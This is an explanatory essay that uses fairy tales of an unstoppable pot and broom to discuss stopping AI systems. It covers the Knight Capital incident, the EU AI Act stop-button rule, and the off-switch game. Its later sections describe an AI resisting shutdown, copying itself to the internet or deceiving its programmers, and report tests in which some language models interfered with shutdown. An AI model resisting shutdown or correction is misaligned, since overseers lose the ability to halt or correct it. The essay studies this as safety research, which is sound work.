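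"Sweet Porridge" has had a film and picture books, but mostly for small children, and nobody of Goethe's standing rewrote it. Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" also gave German speakers the line "Die ich rief, die Geister, werd' ich nun nicht los" (roughly, "I can't get rid of the spirits I called"), which works as a proverb for anyone who has started something regrettable. Many people who use it could not recite the rest of the poem.

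Other likely reasons lie in the stories themselves. The enchanted broom walks about and does a servant's work, so it looks like a robot, while the pot sits on the stove like any other kitchen appliance. The apprentice is also much easier to criticize than the mother. He is clever and lazy, and he meddles with a power he has not mastered, which critics of technology companies would like to say about those companies.

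## What the pot shows about stopping an AI system, and what it leaves out

People can stop a machine only if a stop command exists, someone present knows it and has permission to use it, that person uses it in time, and the machine obeys.

In "Sweet Porridge" a command to stop the pot exists, and the pot obeys as soon as the girl says it. But nobody in the house knows the command, so the town has to wait for the girl to come home. Permission is not the problem in this story, though it easily could be elsewhere. For example, a night watchman may know where the switch is but have orders never to touch it.

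### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a piece of software, much as the mother in the tale loses control of the pot. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the facts but does not make the comparison with the tale. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

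Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started.

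Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The mother is in much the same position when she has eaten enough and the pot keeps cooking.

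The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. The engineers searched for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This started the old function on those servers too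 and made the problem worse, as the apprentice did when he took an axe to the broom.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for stopping the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. There must have been some way to stop the router, since it did eventually stop. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing similar on the router.

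So Knight and the Grimms' household both failed because they lacked knowledge, but each lacked a different kind. The mother can see that it is time to stop the pot but doesn't know how. Knight's engineers could probably have worked out how to cut the connection, but they had no rule for when to give up looking for the fault and do it. Norbert Wiener's worry about machines that outrun their operators also applies, because at 1,500 trades a second, a few minutes of sensible investigation cost a fortune.

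Stopping the router did not undo the trades, either. Knight still had to get rid of several billion dollars' worth of shares, just as the Grimms' townspeople had to eat their way home after the pot stopped.

### A stop button in law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is going wrong and remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for argument.

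The rule therefore requires a command and somebody who knows how and when to use it. Knight's engineers had no such guidance. The words "safe state" matter too, because some machines do harm if they stop halfway through a job.

In the Grimms' tale, the responsible person would be the girl, but she is out. The article requires that people can oversee a system effectively for as long as it is in use. Under a strict reading, that might forbid using the pot while she is away.

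Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

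### Why a broom might prevent its own suspension

A stop button is useless if the system can keep people from pressing it. The pot never prevents anyone from stopping it, so AI researchers have needed a different story for this part of the problem.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of very capable AI, used the broom from *Fantasia* as an example in a 2017 talk at Google. He told Nautilus that the film was a much better illustration of AI going wrong than *The Terminator*. In the talk, he asked the audience to imagine that Mickey Mouse writes a program for the broom. The program gives each outcome a score, say 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom estimates the expected score of each action it could take and picks one with a high score. A full cauldron is the broom's *objective*, the term for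 what an AI system is built or trained to bring about.

One reason the broom floods the room is that the score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, including a dry floor. Soares's more interesting point is that the broom is never certain the cauldron is full. Suppose it puts the chance at 99.9%, so that its expected score is 0.999. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so one more bucket could raise the expected score to 0.9991. The score includes no penalty for fetching that bucket, so the broom fetches it. The same reasoning applies to each bucket after that, so a job that seemed to have a natural end doesn't have one.

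The same arithmetic applies to switching the broom off. A suspended broom can't top up a leaking cauldron, so suspension slightly lowers the expected score. If the broom can predict this, even that small loss gives it a reason to prevent the suspension, without any fear of death or dislike of Mickey. Soares mentioned that a capable system might copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it was safer than it was.

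He then tried the obvious fix, which is to change the score so that once somebody presses a suspend button, the broom gets points for being suspended. But this gives the broom a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If being suspended is the easier way to score, the broom gains by getting someone to press the button, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it gains by keeping people away from the button.

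A programmer could balance the two scores so that the broom expects the same number of points whether or not anyone presses the button. The broom would then have no reason to tamper with the button or to protect it. It would behave as if nobody would ever press it, so it might approve an update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build a helper that ignored the button.

Researchers use the term *shutdown problem* for the problem of building a capable AI system that does its work and still lets people switch it off. A machine that does nothing is easy to switch off, so the difficulty is in meeting both requirements at once.

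Soares considerably reinterprets the broom. In Goethe's poem and in the film, it carries on because it is under a spell, and in neither does it appear to worry about leaks. His argument would work just as well without Mickey. Still, the broom can at least be given this part, because it keeps working while someone tries to stop it. Giving the pot the same part would require changing the tale, since the Grimms' pot stops as soon as the girl tells it to.

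### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a way around the problem: leave the machine unsure of its objective. They model a game between a person and a robot that aims to do whatever is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch it off.

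Suppose, for example, that the action has a 60% chance of being good for the person, worth +10, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the machine does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a person who stops only bad actions | +10 | 0 | +6 |
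| Waits for a person who cannot work the switch | +10 | −20 | −2 |

Weighted by probability, the average value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. The average value of waiting is 6 if the person stops only the bad action. The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision provides information the machine lacks.

The last row is the mother's case. If the person can't work the switch, waiting is no better than acting, and the machine's best choice is to switch itself off. A pot built on this principle and left alone with the mother would not have cooked, which would have left her hungry but kept the porridge out of the street.

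Suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting gives 10, and so does waiting for a person who never makes mistakes, so the machine gains nothing by deferring. If the person wrongly stops one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the machine does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a machine is certain of an action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

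### When people err and machines stop wondering

No real person is perfectly rational, and a machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch the car off.

The machine's confidence affects how often the person can be wrong before waiting stops being the best choice. Suppose she is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one. With the numbers in the table, waiting is best if she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the machine instead puts the chance that the action is good at 95%, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

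Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the earlier model with people of limited judgment and again found that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that the machine may not leave its switch alone, even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information.

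The more serious objection is that the machine may stop being uncertain about what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the four people who devised the game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of Soares's institute. Yudkowsky argues that the machine could block the switch, go on learning what people want by other means, and then act on what it has learned. In the example above, a machine that could find out for itself whether the action was good would also expect 6, without the risk of somebody pressing the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this weakness in their model, where the person at the switch is the machine's only source of information.

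This would be fairly harmless if the machine learned the right thing, but it could be wrong in a way that no further evidence would correct. The post's example is a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the color. Once it had learned their favorite color, it would have no reason to let them switch it off.

Russell replied that such a machine could exist only if its designers had ruled out every other possibility from the start. With sensible starting beliefs it would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. If continuing to observe might do harm, it would have to ask about that too. He added that a machine that slightly misunderstood human wishes but still delivered 99.9% of what people wanted would probably serve them far better than their own efforts.

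Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop deferring once it no longer expected to learn anything useful, even if it was still uncertain, and that it could foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also doubted that any rule people now know how to write would bring a machine close to what they want.

Russell's reply is convincing as long as the possibilities the machine starts with include the truth. Designers therefore have to get those starting beliefs right, and they may fail. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a machine with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or judgment can resist correction even within this framework.

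Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an urgent request to stop is itself good evidence that something is going wrong. A machine with any regard for human preferences should take the request into account, and Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophic resistance still have to show why it wouldn't. He compares such a machine to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

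Today's language models are not designed as players of the off-switch game, so its theorems don't predict what they will do. In tests in 2025 and 2026, most models usually complied with shutdown, but a few often interfered even when explicitly told not to. Clearer instructions generally helped, though *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that they did not always stop the interference.

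### For and against the pot

The pot's main strength as a parable is that it floods a town without malice, resistance or malfunction. Soares chose the broom to avoid the idea of evil machines, but a broom that marches past a boy with an axe still seems to have a will of its own. A cooking pot doesn't give that impression. The mother is also a more useful example than Goethe's meddling apprentice for a firm in Knight's position, with ordinary software and no plan for halting it, because she is only using her own household's pot.

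The pot's weakness as a parable is that it makes knowing the right words look sufficient. A child comes home, says two words and the pot stops, which suggests that a town where everybody knew the phrase would be safe. That is true of the Grimms' pot, because it has no goal that being stopped would interfere with. If it had an objective like the one Soares gave the broom, it would have a reason to keep the girl out of the kitchen, and teaching the whole town the phrase would not be enough.
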